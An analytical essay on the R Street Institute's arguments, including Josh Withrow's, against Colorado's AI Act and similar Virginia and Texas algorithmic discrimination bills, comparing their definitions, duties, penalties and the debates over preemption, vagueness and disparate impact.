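# Josh Withrow on Colorado's AI Act and state algorithmic discrimination bills

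## What the Colorado, Virginia and Texas measures required

Josh Withrow is a resident fellow in technology and innovation at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. He and his colleagues argue against state laws on "high-risk" artificial intelligence, meaning AI that makes or strongly influences decisions about people's jobs, loans, homes or medical care. They mainly criticize a law that Colorado enacted in 2024, a Virginia bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, and the first draft of a Texas bill that legislators scaled back before passing it.

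### The problem the sponsors had in mind

All of these measures concern algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment or impact that results from the use of AI and disfavors people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release on State Representative Manny Rutinel's website, Manny for Colorado, gives the Colorado sponsors' reasons. Rutinel wanted to protect workers and tenants from biased systems, and feared that "hidden and powerful algorithms" would carry past discrimination into the future. Representative Brianna Titone expected the law to build trust and push developers toward fairer products. Senator Robert Rodriguez hoped other states would copy it.

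The release gives no examples, but a well-known one is a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science* in 2019. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, without using race as an input, and treated high costs as a sign of great need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this fault would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

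Lawyers call a result like this a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. It is not automatically illegal. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, note that existing civil rights law requires further analysis before a practice with a disparate impact counts as discriminatory. They also say that Rodriguez, Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Delegate Maldonado of Virginia, who wrote the three states' bills, discussed coordination at the same forum for state legislators. That helps explain why the bills share so much vocabulary.

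### Colorado's law as signed

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. Its main requirements were to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed them and then rewrote the law.

Colorado's act defined a developer as a business that builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as a business that uses one. If a property company bought a program that scores rental applicants, the software maker would be the developer and the property company would be the deployer. Nearly all their duties depended on whether the program was a high-risk AI system, meaning one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one.

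Colorado's act defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets any of eight things, or on their cost or terms. The eight were education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing (such as a rented apartment), insurance and legal services.

Under the substantial factor test, an AI system had to generate the factor, and the factor had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Any AI prediction or recommendation about a person that served as "a basis" for the decision was enough. A leasing agent who read an AI-generated score, reviewed the application and then made their own decision would still have been using a high-risk system. Rice and colleagues describe the role that AI must play in a decision as the most debated point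 in bills of this kind. They place "substantial factor" midway between a looser test that requires AI only to facilitate a decision and a stricter one that requires it to control the decision.

The act excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded 18 kinds of everyday technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and customer chatbots with a suitable use policy, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

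The software maker had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. That duty reached only risks that the maker knew of or could reasonably have foreseen, and only those that came from using the product as it was meant to be used and as the contract provided. Most of its specific duties were about writing things down and passing them on. It owed the property company:

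- a statement of foreseeable uses and known harmful ones;
- a high-level summary of the types of training data, and the measures it used to check that data for bias;
- the program's known limitations and discrimination risks, how the maker had tested for them, and what it had done to reduce them;
- instructions for using and monitoring the program, with whatever else the property company needed for its own impact assessment.

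The maker also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks. If its testing showed that a deployed system had caused or probably caused discrimination, the maker had at most ninety days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer. The same deadline applied if a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. Trade secrets were exempt from these disclosures.

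The property company also owed reasonable care, but it had more to do. It had to run a risk management program, a standing policy that set out the people and procedures it would use to find and reduce discrimination risks. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size and a published framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

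The company also had to complete a written impact assessment of the scoring program, covering its purpose, benefits, inputs, outputs, limitations, discrimination risks and safeguards. It had to repeat the assessment at least yearly and within ninety days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the program. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment that the company had prepared for another law would count if it was similar enough.

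Colorado's act would have affected apartment applicants mainly through notices. Before the decision, the company had to tell the applicant that it was using an AI program, for what purpose and for what kind of decision. If it turned the applicant down, it had to give the main reasons, including how far the program had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where that was technically feasible. Whatever the AI's risk level, a business offering a system meant to interact with consumers also had to tell them it was AI, unless that was obvious.

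Reasonable care is an open-ended standard, and the drafters gave businesses a way to show they had met it. If the attorney general sued a company that had complied with its section of the act and any rules the attorney general had issued, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption with strong enough evidence. The presumption did not apply in other lawsuits, such as an ordinary housing discrimination claim.

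The act also offered an affirmative defense, which the accused business had to prove. It applied if the business had found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

The act's operative sections impose a duty of care rather than a ban on discriminatory results, although an article for the National Association of Attorneys General describes such results as unlawful under the act. Rice and colleagues explain that a flat prohibition is more likely to bring strict liability, under which a business is liable for the outcome however careful it was, while a duty of care lets a court consider circumstances and industry standards.

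Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals had no right to sue under it. The bill classes a violation as an unfair trade practice and names no dollar penalty. The maximum penalty comes from the state's Consumer Protection Act, and the National Association of Attorneys General puts it at $20,000 per violation.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed the developer's impact assessment on to consumers. It still had to use reasonable care, give notices and hear appeals. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. The act also exempted systems that a federal agency had approved and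 some AI health-care recommendations that a clinician must act on. Anyone claiming an exemption had to prove that it applied.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's act with reservations. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, he was particularly concerned about the disparate impact standard and hoped for federal action that would preempt, or displace, state law. He worried that businesses working across state lines would have to follow many differing state laws at once.

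### How Virginia and Texas departed from the model

Virginia's bill, HB 2094, and the first Texas bill, HB 1709, kept Colorado's structure of developers, deployers and high-risk systems, but the Texas law that passed, HB 149, did not.

| | Colorado AI Act (signed 2024) | Virginia HB 2094 (vetoed 2025) | Texas HB 1709 (first draft) | Texas HB 149 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an AI output triggers the duties | It assists the decision and could alter it | It decides the matter without meaningful human consideration | It is likely to alter the decision and outweighs every other factor | No such test; covers AI systems generally |
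| Impact assessment | For each system, then yearly and after substantial changes | Before first use and before significant updates | For each system, then yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Standard for discrimination | Reasonable care | Reasonable care | Reasonable care | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Small firms | Partial exemption | No exemption | Full exemption | No exemption |
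| Time to fix a violation after notice | None guaranteed | 45 days, if the attorney general allows it | 30 days | 60 days |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $20,000 | Up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if willful | $50,000 to $100,000, or $80,000 to $200,000 for banned uses and incurable violations | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not |

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) borrowed the phrase "substantial factor" but changed its meaning. An AI output had to be the "principal basis" for a decision, which the bill defined as use without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. The bill would not have covered the apartment program if the leasing agent weighed the score and then decided independently. Virginia's list of excluded technologies also lacked Colorado's proviso, so a chatbot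 with a suitable use policy stayed excluded regardless of its role in a decision.

Where the bill applied, its duties resembled Colorado's. Deployers had to have a risk program and complete an impact assessment before they used a system, and developers had to give them similar documentation. But consumers would get an explanation and an appeal only when an adverse decision used personal data they had not supplied themselves. Neither developers nor deployers had a standing duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

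Virginia's bill excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer", yet it listed access to employment among the consequential decisions. The law firm Ogletree Deakins concluded that the bill ostensibly still covered job applicants. The drafters said they aimed to protect consumers and ensure they received information about decisions affecting them. The governor vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy.

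Fortune (2025) reported that Capriglione filed the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, shortly before Christmas 2024. Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence* quotes him on approaching AI's spread through daily life "with necessary care".

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* would have covered the tenant score only if it weighed more heavily than any other factor in the decision, and it exempted all small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. Covered businesses faced heavier duties than in Colorado. The list of consequential decisions spanned 13 fields, adding criminal sentencing, utilities, transportation and elections, among others. Distributors had duties alongside developers and deployers. A deployer with reason to know that a system broke the rules had to suspend it immediately,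 and a developer might have to recall it. The draft also banned some uses, including social scoring (rating people on their behavior or personal characteristics) and AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions.

On 14 March 2025 Capriglione proposed a replacement, which the law firm Fisher Phillips described as walking back the first bill. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas law, *H.B. No. 149*, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the law, a disparate impact alone is not enough to demonstrate that intent.

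Under Colorado's approach, the attorney general could ask whether the hospital program's maker had taken reasonable care to discover that cost was a poor measure of need, unless the health-care exemption applied. Under the discrimination section of Texas's HB 149, the attorney general would have to show that somebody meant to disfavor Black patients. The racial gap in the scores could be used as evidence but would not be enough on its own. The Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 lists the perpetuation of bias among the problems witnesses had raised. It describes unchecked systems doing this inadvertently, which is the kind of bias an intent test is least able to address.

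HB 149 dropped the reasonable care standard and most of the requirements that went with it. It has no high-risk category and does not require businesses to prepare impact assessments, risk policies or developer reports. It also omits the explanation and appeal that the first draft would have given consumers. Government agencies and health-care providers must still disclose that a person is dealing with AI. The ban on social scoring now applies only to governmental bodies, and the ban on manipulation covers systems deliberately aimed at encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. The bill still contains a presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care.

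According to IAPP, Capriglione said that Colorado regulates high-risk uses while Texas responds to harm from misuse. The investigation powers in Texas fit that description. Once a consumer complains, the Texas attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards. HB 1709 would have required businesses to document much of this in advance, whether or not anyone had complained.

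## What Withrow and his R Street colleagues have argued

R Street mainly objects that laws like Colorado's make businesses search for discrimination before anyone has shown that it happened. Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow at the institute, has made most of that argument. Withrow does not appear to have published anything under his name alone about the Colorado AI Act, HB 2094 or TRAIGA. His clearest statement on state AI rules is an article he and Thierer published in June 2026.

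### Withrow's signed work

Withrow joined R Street in February 2022, according to *Josh Withrow is joining the R Street Institute* (2022), which first ran in Politico Playbook. *Josh Withrow*, a profile on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, lists his earlier jobs as director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation and senior policy analyst at FreedomWorks, a conservative advocacy group. He has degrees in medieval studies, classics and history. He studies antitrust and other government action that affects technology companies, and favors free markets as the better route to competition and innovation.

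Much of Withrow's testimony to state legislatures concerns what people may see and download online. The R Street Institute's *Testimony* listing shows that he opposed a New Hampshire bill on device content restrictions on 4 February 2025. The next day, Thierer opposed LB 642, Nebraska's proposed Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act. Withrow's other entries include a Rhode Island social media bill and an app-store bill from spring 2025, and a New Hampshire bill on app-store age checks from January 2026. Advanced Television's *Josh Withrow* covers an opinion piece in which he argued against blocking websites to fight piracy.

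In *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (R Street Institute, 2026), Withrow and Thierer urged large technology companies, the public and policymakers to reject a trade that the White House was considering, according to press reports. The companies would support a package of online safety bills in return for some federal preemption of state and local AI rules.

Withrow and Thierer disliked both halves of the bargain. They expected the Kids Online Safety Act to do the most damage of the safety bills. The version the Senate passed in 2024 would impose a duty of care on online platforms, which they argued would force platforms to take down anything that might conceivably promote harms as vague as "anxiety". They also argued that the Federal Trade Commission would end up defining which speech broke the rule, in violation of the First Amendment. They objected as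 well to the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check every mobile user's age and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloaded an app. In their view, court rulings against age-verification and parental-notification mandates had already shown such rules to be unconstitutional. That is less settled than they suggest, since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornographic websites in 2025.

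Withrow and Thierer noted that nobody outside the talks knew the details of the preemption under discussion, and they doubted that it would be comprehensive. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, a federal law with so many holes that every existing state AI rule would survive and many more could follow. Congress would also have added new federal requirements for online speech. A company selling tenant-scoring software nationwide would still have to follow each state's AI rules, and social media companies would be worse off than before.

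This objection makes sense only if broad preemption is worth having, which Withrow and Thierer assume in the passage without discussing Colorado's rules or explaining what is wrong with them. Their criticism of the safety bill's duty of care also does not easily apply to Colorado's duty of reasonable care. They object that platforms would remove lawful speech, but no speech is removed when a landlord rejects an applicant because of a score.

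After the November 2026 elections, R Street divided the subject in much the same way in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), with several scholars each signing a part. Thierer wrote about state AI laws. He expected a Democratic Congress to prefer investigations to comprehensive AI legislation, which would leave states free to add rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing. Withrow covered antitrust and predicted congressional hearings that would prepare the ground for cases against large technology companies. Thierer also described a "crazy-quilt" of state chatbot policies in Pluribus News' *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*.

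Withrow has jointly endorsed the view that Congress should not accept bad speech laws in exchange for partial preemption. R Street's detailed reasons for opposing the Colorado model come from Thierer, his co-signers, or articles best credited to the institute. Withrow may well agree with these reasons, but it would be wrong to present them as his.

### Relying on existing law

Thierer testified against Virginia's bill before a House subcommittee on 27 January 2025. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), he argued that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal" under state and federal civil rights law. Virginia's code already dealt with discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, and its consumer protection rules punished unfair and deceptive practices. He wanted legislators to amend those laws where they did not clearly cover algorithms.

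He also named alternatives, such as a narrower Virginia bill requiring a clear disclosure on AI-generated content. Another was Utah's "sandbox", in which companies work with the state on new AI applications and negotiate ways to reduce their regulatory risk.

After the legislature passed HB 2094, Thierer and Robert Melvin, who handles R Street's state government affairs in the northeast, signed a veto request from the R Street Institute (2025). They asked Virginia to apply existing law as problems developed, then add targeted rules where it found gaps. Thierer had argued similarly about Texas, where he and 23 others signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. Withrow did not sign it. The coalition wanted a minimal framework that would help current laws work for AI, and it too recommended Utah's approach.

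R Street doesn't oppose every new AI rule, but it wants someone to find a gap in existing law first. Bills on the Colorado model define algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact, so Thierer's claim that it is already illegal is true almost by definition, but whether anyone would detect it is a harder question.

R Street's own writing on Colorado is also in tension with that claim. R Street's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* endorsed Governor Polis's complaint that most discrimination laws target intentional conduct, while Colorado's act regulated results regardless of intent. If Polis was right, the act reached some unintended bias that existing law misses, so existing law is not a full substitute. If existing law does reach unintended bias, the act departed from it less than Polis and R Street suggested. The hospital program that Obermeyer's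 team studied is an example of the kind of bias at issue, because its bias could arise without anyone intending it.

The main reply to R Street is that people often cannot tell that an algorithm judged them. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that state legislators were increasingly looking at parts of life where Americans encounter AI but "may not know it". Existing law depends heavily on complaints, but a rejected tenant usually sees only the rejection, and someone who does not know that a program scored them has no reason to question the score. Even applicants who knew could not see how the program had scored everyone else. Obermeyer's team found the hospital program's racial gap by comparing the scores and health of many patients, and no patient could have discovered that gap from their own treatment.

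The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, wants legislation to deal with this directly. EPIC (2026) testified for a New York bill that would require companies to tell people before using AI in decisions about their lives, and let them opt out or appeal. The bill would also require regular independent audits. EPIC also opposed Virginia's HB 2094, but because it considered the bill too weak. In *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), the group complained that companies could decide for themselves that the bill did not apply to them.

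A notice lets one applicant ask questions, but only testing across many applicants can reveal a disparate impact. R Street's approach could accommodate the notice because it allows targeted rules for proven gaps. Thierer had also already spoken more favorably of a disclosure bill, although that one concerned AI-generated content. Mandatory testing in advance is much harder to reconcile with R Street's approach.

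R Street's critics have the better argument on the narrow question of detection. Existing law can punish discrimination once someone finds it, but often provides no way to find it. Texas's HB 149 has this weakness in most private settings, because the attorney general must wait for a complaint from someone who may not know about the AI system.

### Waiting for proof of harm

R Street Institute's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret*, published in August 2025, proposed a "try-first" order of policymaking. Companies would introduce their products, and lawmakers would then study any harms that followed and ask whether new rules could address them. Lawmakers would regulate only after that, in consultation with the people affected. Thierer had made a related argument in Virginia, saying that HB 2094 rested on "speculative future harms" from technologies that few people yet used.

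Some AI harms are hypothetical, but automated scoring had already done harm when Colorado acted. Hospitals were using the program that Obermeyer's team studied at least five years earlier. One can still doubt that Colorado chose good remedies, or that such cases are common enough to justify them.

R Street also questioned whether businesses could remove bias at all. The August article describes bias as inherent in systems that learn from huge datasets and generate the most probable next word, and warns that attempts to train it away can tilt the output in other directions. This worry is reasonable for chatbots, but many of the programs these laws cover do not work that way, and the hospital program had a specific fault that Obermeyer's team could trace.

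Thierer brought free speech into the argument in April 2025 with *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, an R Street Institute article he wrote with Dean Ball and Greg Lukianoff. They imagined authorities punishing a library and a publisher for supplying the books that had inspired a bigot's actions. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits a tenant-scoring program, because a company that sells such a program knows that landlords buy it to choose between applicants.

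R Street has also repeatedly argued that the state bills import European regulation. An R Street article on the Virginia veto traces the bills to a working group of legislators from more than 45 states, whose model combined parts of the European Union's AI Act with the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In his Virginia testimony, Thierer pointed out that the United States had 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies by market value, while Europe had two. He blamed the gap on European rules that restrict innovation by default and cost more than small firms can afford.

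Those figures show that Europe is behind, but they give little evidence of why. The AI Act's first obligations took effect in February 2025, days after Thierer testified, so they cannot have caused the gap. The EU's main data protection law dates from 2018, when American companies already dominated the industry. Europe's divided markets and smaller supply of venture capital are other possible causes, and a count of large companies cannot separate their effects from those of regulation.

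The state bills also differ in some ways from the European approach as R Street describes it. Thierer told the Virginia subcommittee that innovators would face a "highly politicized permitting process", but HB 2094 required businesses to assess their systems, not to obtain permits. The August article said Colorado was imposing a guilty-until-proven-innocent standard, but the act included a presumption in favor of businesses that followed its rules. R Street's objection to the work involved in following those rules is stronger.

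### Preemption and the learning period

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group in April that the best course was for Congress to preempt state and local rules that obstruct interstate trade in AI services and speech. He doubted that members could agree on a national framework to replace those rules, so as a fallback he suggested that Congress declare a "learning period", a time-limited moratorium on certain new federal, state and local AI rules.

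He expected the pause to give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and policymakers time to learn which problems deserved regulation. He wanted it to cover at least state rules on the most powerful AI models, and he asked Congress to consider including discrimination laws like Colorado's. Older laws of general application would stay in force, so the proposal depends on the existing-law argument and has the same weakness over detection.

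Policymakers can learn about harms only if someone records them. Colorado's impact assessments and discrimination reports would have provided some of those records, and a moratorium on such laws would stop states from requiring them. Congress could solve this problem by pairing a moratorium with research access or a reporting requirement, but Thierer's filing proposes neither.

Thierer cited two precedents, and neither is very reassuring about the time limit. Congress barred states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce and internet access in 1998, then made the ban permanent in 2016. In 2004 it restricted federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight, a restriction that runs until 2028. Spaceflight also differs from tenant screening because passengers must be warned of the risks and consent to them.

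In June 2025, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Thierer wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that a moratorium then before Congress would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their AI laws. A ban on enforcement goes further than a ban on new rules because it can also apply to laws that governors have already signed.

Thierer (2025) pressed the point again in September, when *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* urged a House subcommittee to act promptly. He also signed a coalition letter to Congress that Independent Women (2026) published in January. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* presented temporary preemption as a way to establish federal leadership without "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome".

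In its August 2025 article, R Street accepted that states may regulate how their residents use AI in specific contexts, for instance by setting training requirements for professionals, but denied that they may dictate AI development for the whole country. By that test, much of Colorado's act looks like legitimate state regulation. Requiring a Denver landlord to tell an applicant about a score, for example, concerns the use of AI in Colorado. The act's duties on an out-of-state software maker are closer to what R Street wants Congress to stop.

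Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, took a position between those of R Street and the act's defenders. R Street's August article quotes him calling the act "problematic" and in need of repair. But in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he opposed a broad moratorium on state AI laws and endorsed an offer from attorneys general of both parties to work with Congress on the subject.

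## Whether the legal standards are too vague

Withrow and Thierer objected to vague terms in the Kids Online Safety Act, and other critics made a similar complaint about the Colorado AI Act. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the act's definition of a high-risk system "far too vague" in *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers*. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block the act, partly on the ground that businesses could not tell what it required.

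Critics often treat three complaints as one. They say that nobody can tell which software the act covers, that the duty to foresee discrimination has no clear limit, and that a business could be liable for a result it never intended. The third complaint is not really about vagueness.

### One hiring program under the act

Reason Foundation's example was software that filters out incomplete job applications. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications. Its program removes 40 as incomplete and ranks the other 360. A recruiter then reads the top 30 and decides whom to interview.

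The filter may not count as AI under the act, which covered only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A web form that rejects an application because a box is empty follows a fixed rule, so it probably isn't covered, while a language model that judges whether the work history in a résumé is complete probably is. Many products fall between these two. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, warned state senators that AI and software "are not easily distinguished".

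If the filter is AI, the employer's best argument is that the act excluded any system intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", an exclusion Reason Foundation does not mention. Unlike the exclusion for spreadsheets and spell-checkers, this one had no exception for consequential decisions, so a filter that qualified would be exempt from the high-risk rules even if it rejected an applicant.

This filter is less certain to qualify, because the Colorado General Assembly did not define the phrase. The European Union's AI Act uses the same words and gives examples, including software that detects duplicates among a large number of applications. Checking for missing pages looks similar. But Colorado's exclusion applied to a system, and this employer has one program that both filters and ranks. The act does not explain whether to treat that program as one system or two. If it is one, its purpose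 is more than procedural, and the exclusion probably would not cover the filter.

The answer would then depend on what happens to the applicant. If the program permanently deletes an incomplete application, the applicant loses a chance at a job, and the act listed employment opportunities among its consequential decisions. If it emails the applicant to ask for the missing page, the effect on their prospects is probably not material. The act did not define "material", so the cases in between are uncertain.

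The ranking is much easier to classify. A rank is a recommendation about a person, and the recruiter uses it as a basis for choosing whom to interview. That makes it a substantial factor, no matter how carefully the recruiter reads the top 30 files. No one reads the other 330 applications. The employer could avoid the high-risk rules if the recruiter ignored the ranks and read every application.

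Reason Foundation complained that the act gave no guidance on how much AI must assist a decision. The act set no minimum percentage or weight, but it did set a test, with a low threshold. xAI argued that the phrase "any use" was so amorphous that it covered virtually all uses of AI. That argument overlooks the requirement of a consequential decision about a person, and it is mainly an objection to breadth. A broad law can still be clear, and this one was clear about ranking. xAI also stated flatly that Grok was a high-risk system under the act. It had to show that the act applied to it in order to sue, but the statement fits poorly with its claim that the definition was too vague.

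In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) asked for clearer definitions of "substantial factor", "consequential decision" and two other terms on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association and its partners. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which legislators had set up to study the act, reported firm disagreement over "substantial factor" in a draft and made no substantive recommendation on it. Some of that disagreement was about what the term should cover, not whether its meaning was clear. The law that replaced the act in May 2026 addresses much of the hiring example, since its test explicitly mentions ranking and excludes clerical uses, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

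### What reasonable care would require

Because the ranking is high-risk, the employer would have to run a risk program, complete an impact assessment and send notices to applicants. It would also have to review the ranking at least once a year to ensure it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. These tasks are clear enough, but the act gave little indication of how thoroughly to do them.

Suppose the 360 ranked applicants are 180 men and 180 women, and the top 30 contains 20 men and 10 women. Women reach the recruiter at half the rate of men. The act did not specify how large a gap should worry the employer or which statistical test to use. An impact assessment had to include "any metrics" the employer used to evaluate the program, but the act required no particular metric. Colorado's drafters could have adopted a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, but did not. Those guidelines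 generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparate impact, and the women's rate in this example is well below that threshold.

Some risks are easy to foresee. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An employer whose program learned from its own mostly male past hires should be able to foresee a similar result. Reason Foundation raised a harder case, in which women lose out more often because of family obligations. A program might cause this by penalizing career gaps, even if no one had thought about who tends to have them.

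Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, argued in a letter seeking a veto that nobody can always pinpoint the source of a discriminatory outcome, which might be the training data or the person who approves the decision. The act partly addressed this problem by giving the software maker and the employer separate duties. The employer, for instance, would have to consider the effect of its own choice to stop reading after 30 names.

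xAI objected that the act left "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" undefined. The usual reply is that reasonable care is a familiar legal standard. American courts have long applied it to drivers, doctors and property owners, and they work out what it requires from the circumstances. That reply is only partly reassuring here, because a driver's lawyer can consult thousands of past cases and this employer's lawyer cannot. Colorado would have accumulated such cases slowly, since only the attorney general could sue.

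The attorney general could have filled some of the gaps with rules on impact assessments and on the presumption of reasonable care. In late April 2026, about two months before the act was due to take effect, those rules were still not final.

The presumption gave businesses a route to compliance, but to qualify for it this employer would need, among other things, a risk program that was itself "reasonable" for its size and the sensitivity of its data. The employer would still have to judge what was reasonable, although a published framework such as NIST's would help.

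Reason Foundation also claimed that the act made businesses prove their own compliance. Businesses did have to prove exemptions and the affirmative defense, but nothing in the act relieved the attorney general of proving a violation. The complaint about the open-ended duty is the stronger of the two that are actually about vagueness. A careful employer could work out that the act covered its ranking program and still not know how much testing would be enough.

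### Liability without intent

Governor Polis's complaint about intent, which R Street endorsed, is separate from the question of vagueness. In his signing statement, which Reason Foundation quotes, he objected to regulating "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" and encouraged legislators to reexamine the idea before the act took effect.

An employer could understand such a rule and still object to it. If Colorado had required women to reach the recruiter at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate, the rule would have been clear, but an employer with no wish to discriminate could still have broken it. A ban on intentional discrimination can be hard to apply, because someone has to prove what a company intended when it bought a program. Clearer definitions would help a business that is unsure whether the act applies, but they would not satisfy Polis.

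Reason Foundation went further than Polis and wrote that plaintiffs in most Colorado discrimination cases must prove intentional conduct. Even if that is true of most cases, it leaves out part of the law on hiring. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars job requirements that disproportionately exclude Black applicants and are unrelated to job performance, whatever the employer intended.

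Congress wrote a version of that rule into the statute in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

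xAI's complaint contradicts Reason Foundation on this point. It lists several federal laws, along with their Colorado counterparts, and states that they "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the areas the act covered. If xAI is right about that, the act's concern with results was much less novel than Reason Foundation claimed.

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered only "unlawful" impacts, which most naturally means that an impact had to break some other law to count. On that reading, a hospital could rank applicants by whether they held a nursing license, because the job requires one, even if this reduced the share of men on the list. Polis was right that the act did not require intent, but in hiring it mostly made businesses look for a kind of discrimination that federal law had prohibited for half a century.

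The word "unlawful" does cause uncertainty where the other laws are unsettled. Two federal appeals courts have held that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not outside job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Their rulings do not bind courts in Colorado. If the program unintentionally ranked older applicants lower, the employer would need legal advice on whether that impact was unlawful.

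### What Polis and Weiser wanted to change

Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published a letter promising to revise the act, which Rodriguez had sponsored. They reported that Colorado businesses feared high costs from "an overly broad definition of AI" combined with advance disclosure duties. They planned to limit the definition to the riskiest systems and to focus on developers instead of small companies that use other firms' software. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact. They did not repeat Polis's request to reconsider liability without intent.

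Weiser returned to the subject in May 2025, when senators were considering a bill to amend the act. He found the bill inadequate and recommended a year's delay if they could not fix its problems before the session ended. He suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose that they use AI in consequential decisions, and that developers could carry out any impact assessments, with an exemption for startups. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

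Weiser's doubts deserve weight because he alone would have enforced the act. They were mostly about how much work it required and who should do it, though he also thought the line between AI and other software was unclear. His proposal would make compliance simpler for the employer in the hiring example. But checking the actual shortlist for discrimination requires knowing who applied and how far down the list the recruiter read, which the developer of a ranking program may not know.

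### Groups that wanted stronger laws

Some civil rights and consumer groups thought the exemptions were too wide. ACLU of Colorado's *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), a presentation on the act, listed the exclusion for narrow procedural tasks under "loopholes in definitions". For example, if an online form works badly with screen-reading software, blind applicants may submit incomplete forms more often. An application filter that removed those forms could escape the act's high-risk rules because its task looked procedural.

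The digital rights group EFF called the act "a solid foundation" but wanted individuals to be able to sue, because no agency has the resources to pursue every violation. Residents of Illinois and Texas have similar biometric privacy rights on paper, but EFF argued that those in Illinois are far better protected in practice because they can sue. EFF also wanted to remove the presumption of reasonable care, fearing that it would make discrimination harder for individuals to prove. That fear looks mistaken, since the presumption applied only in cases brought by the attorney general.

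Virginia's narrower bill, HB 2094, drew stronger criticism. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argued that the loopholes the group had complained about would have made the bill almost meaningless in practice. For example, the bill would not have covered the hiring program's ranking if the recruiter gave the decision meaningful consideration. EPIC welcomed the veto, which industry groups had also sought.

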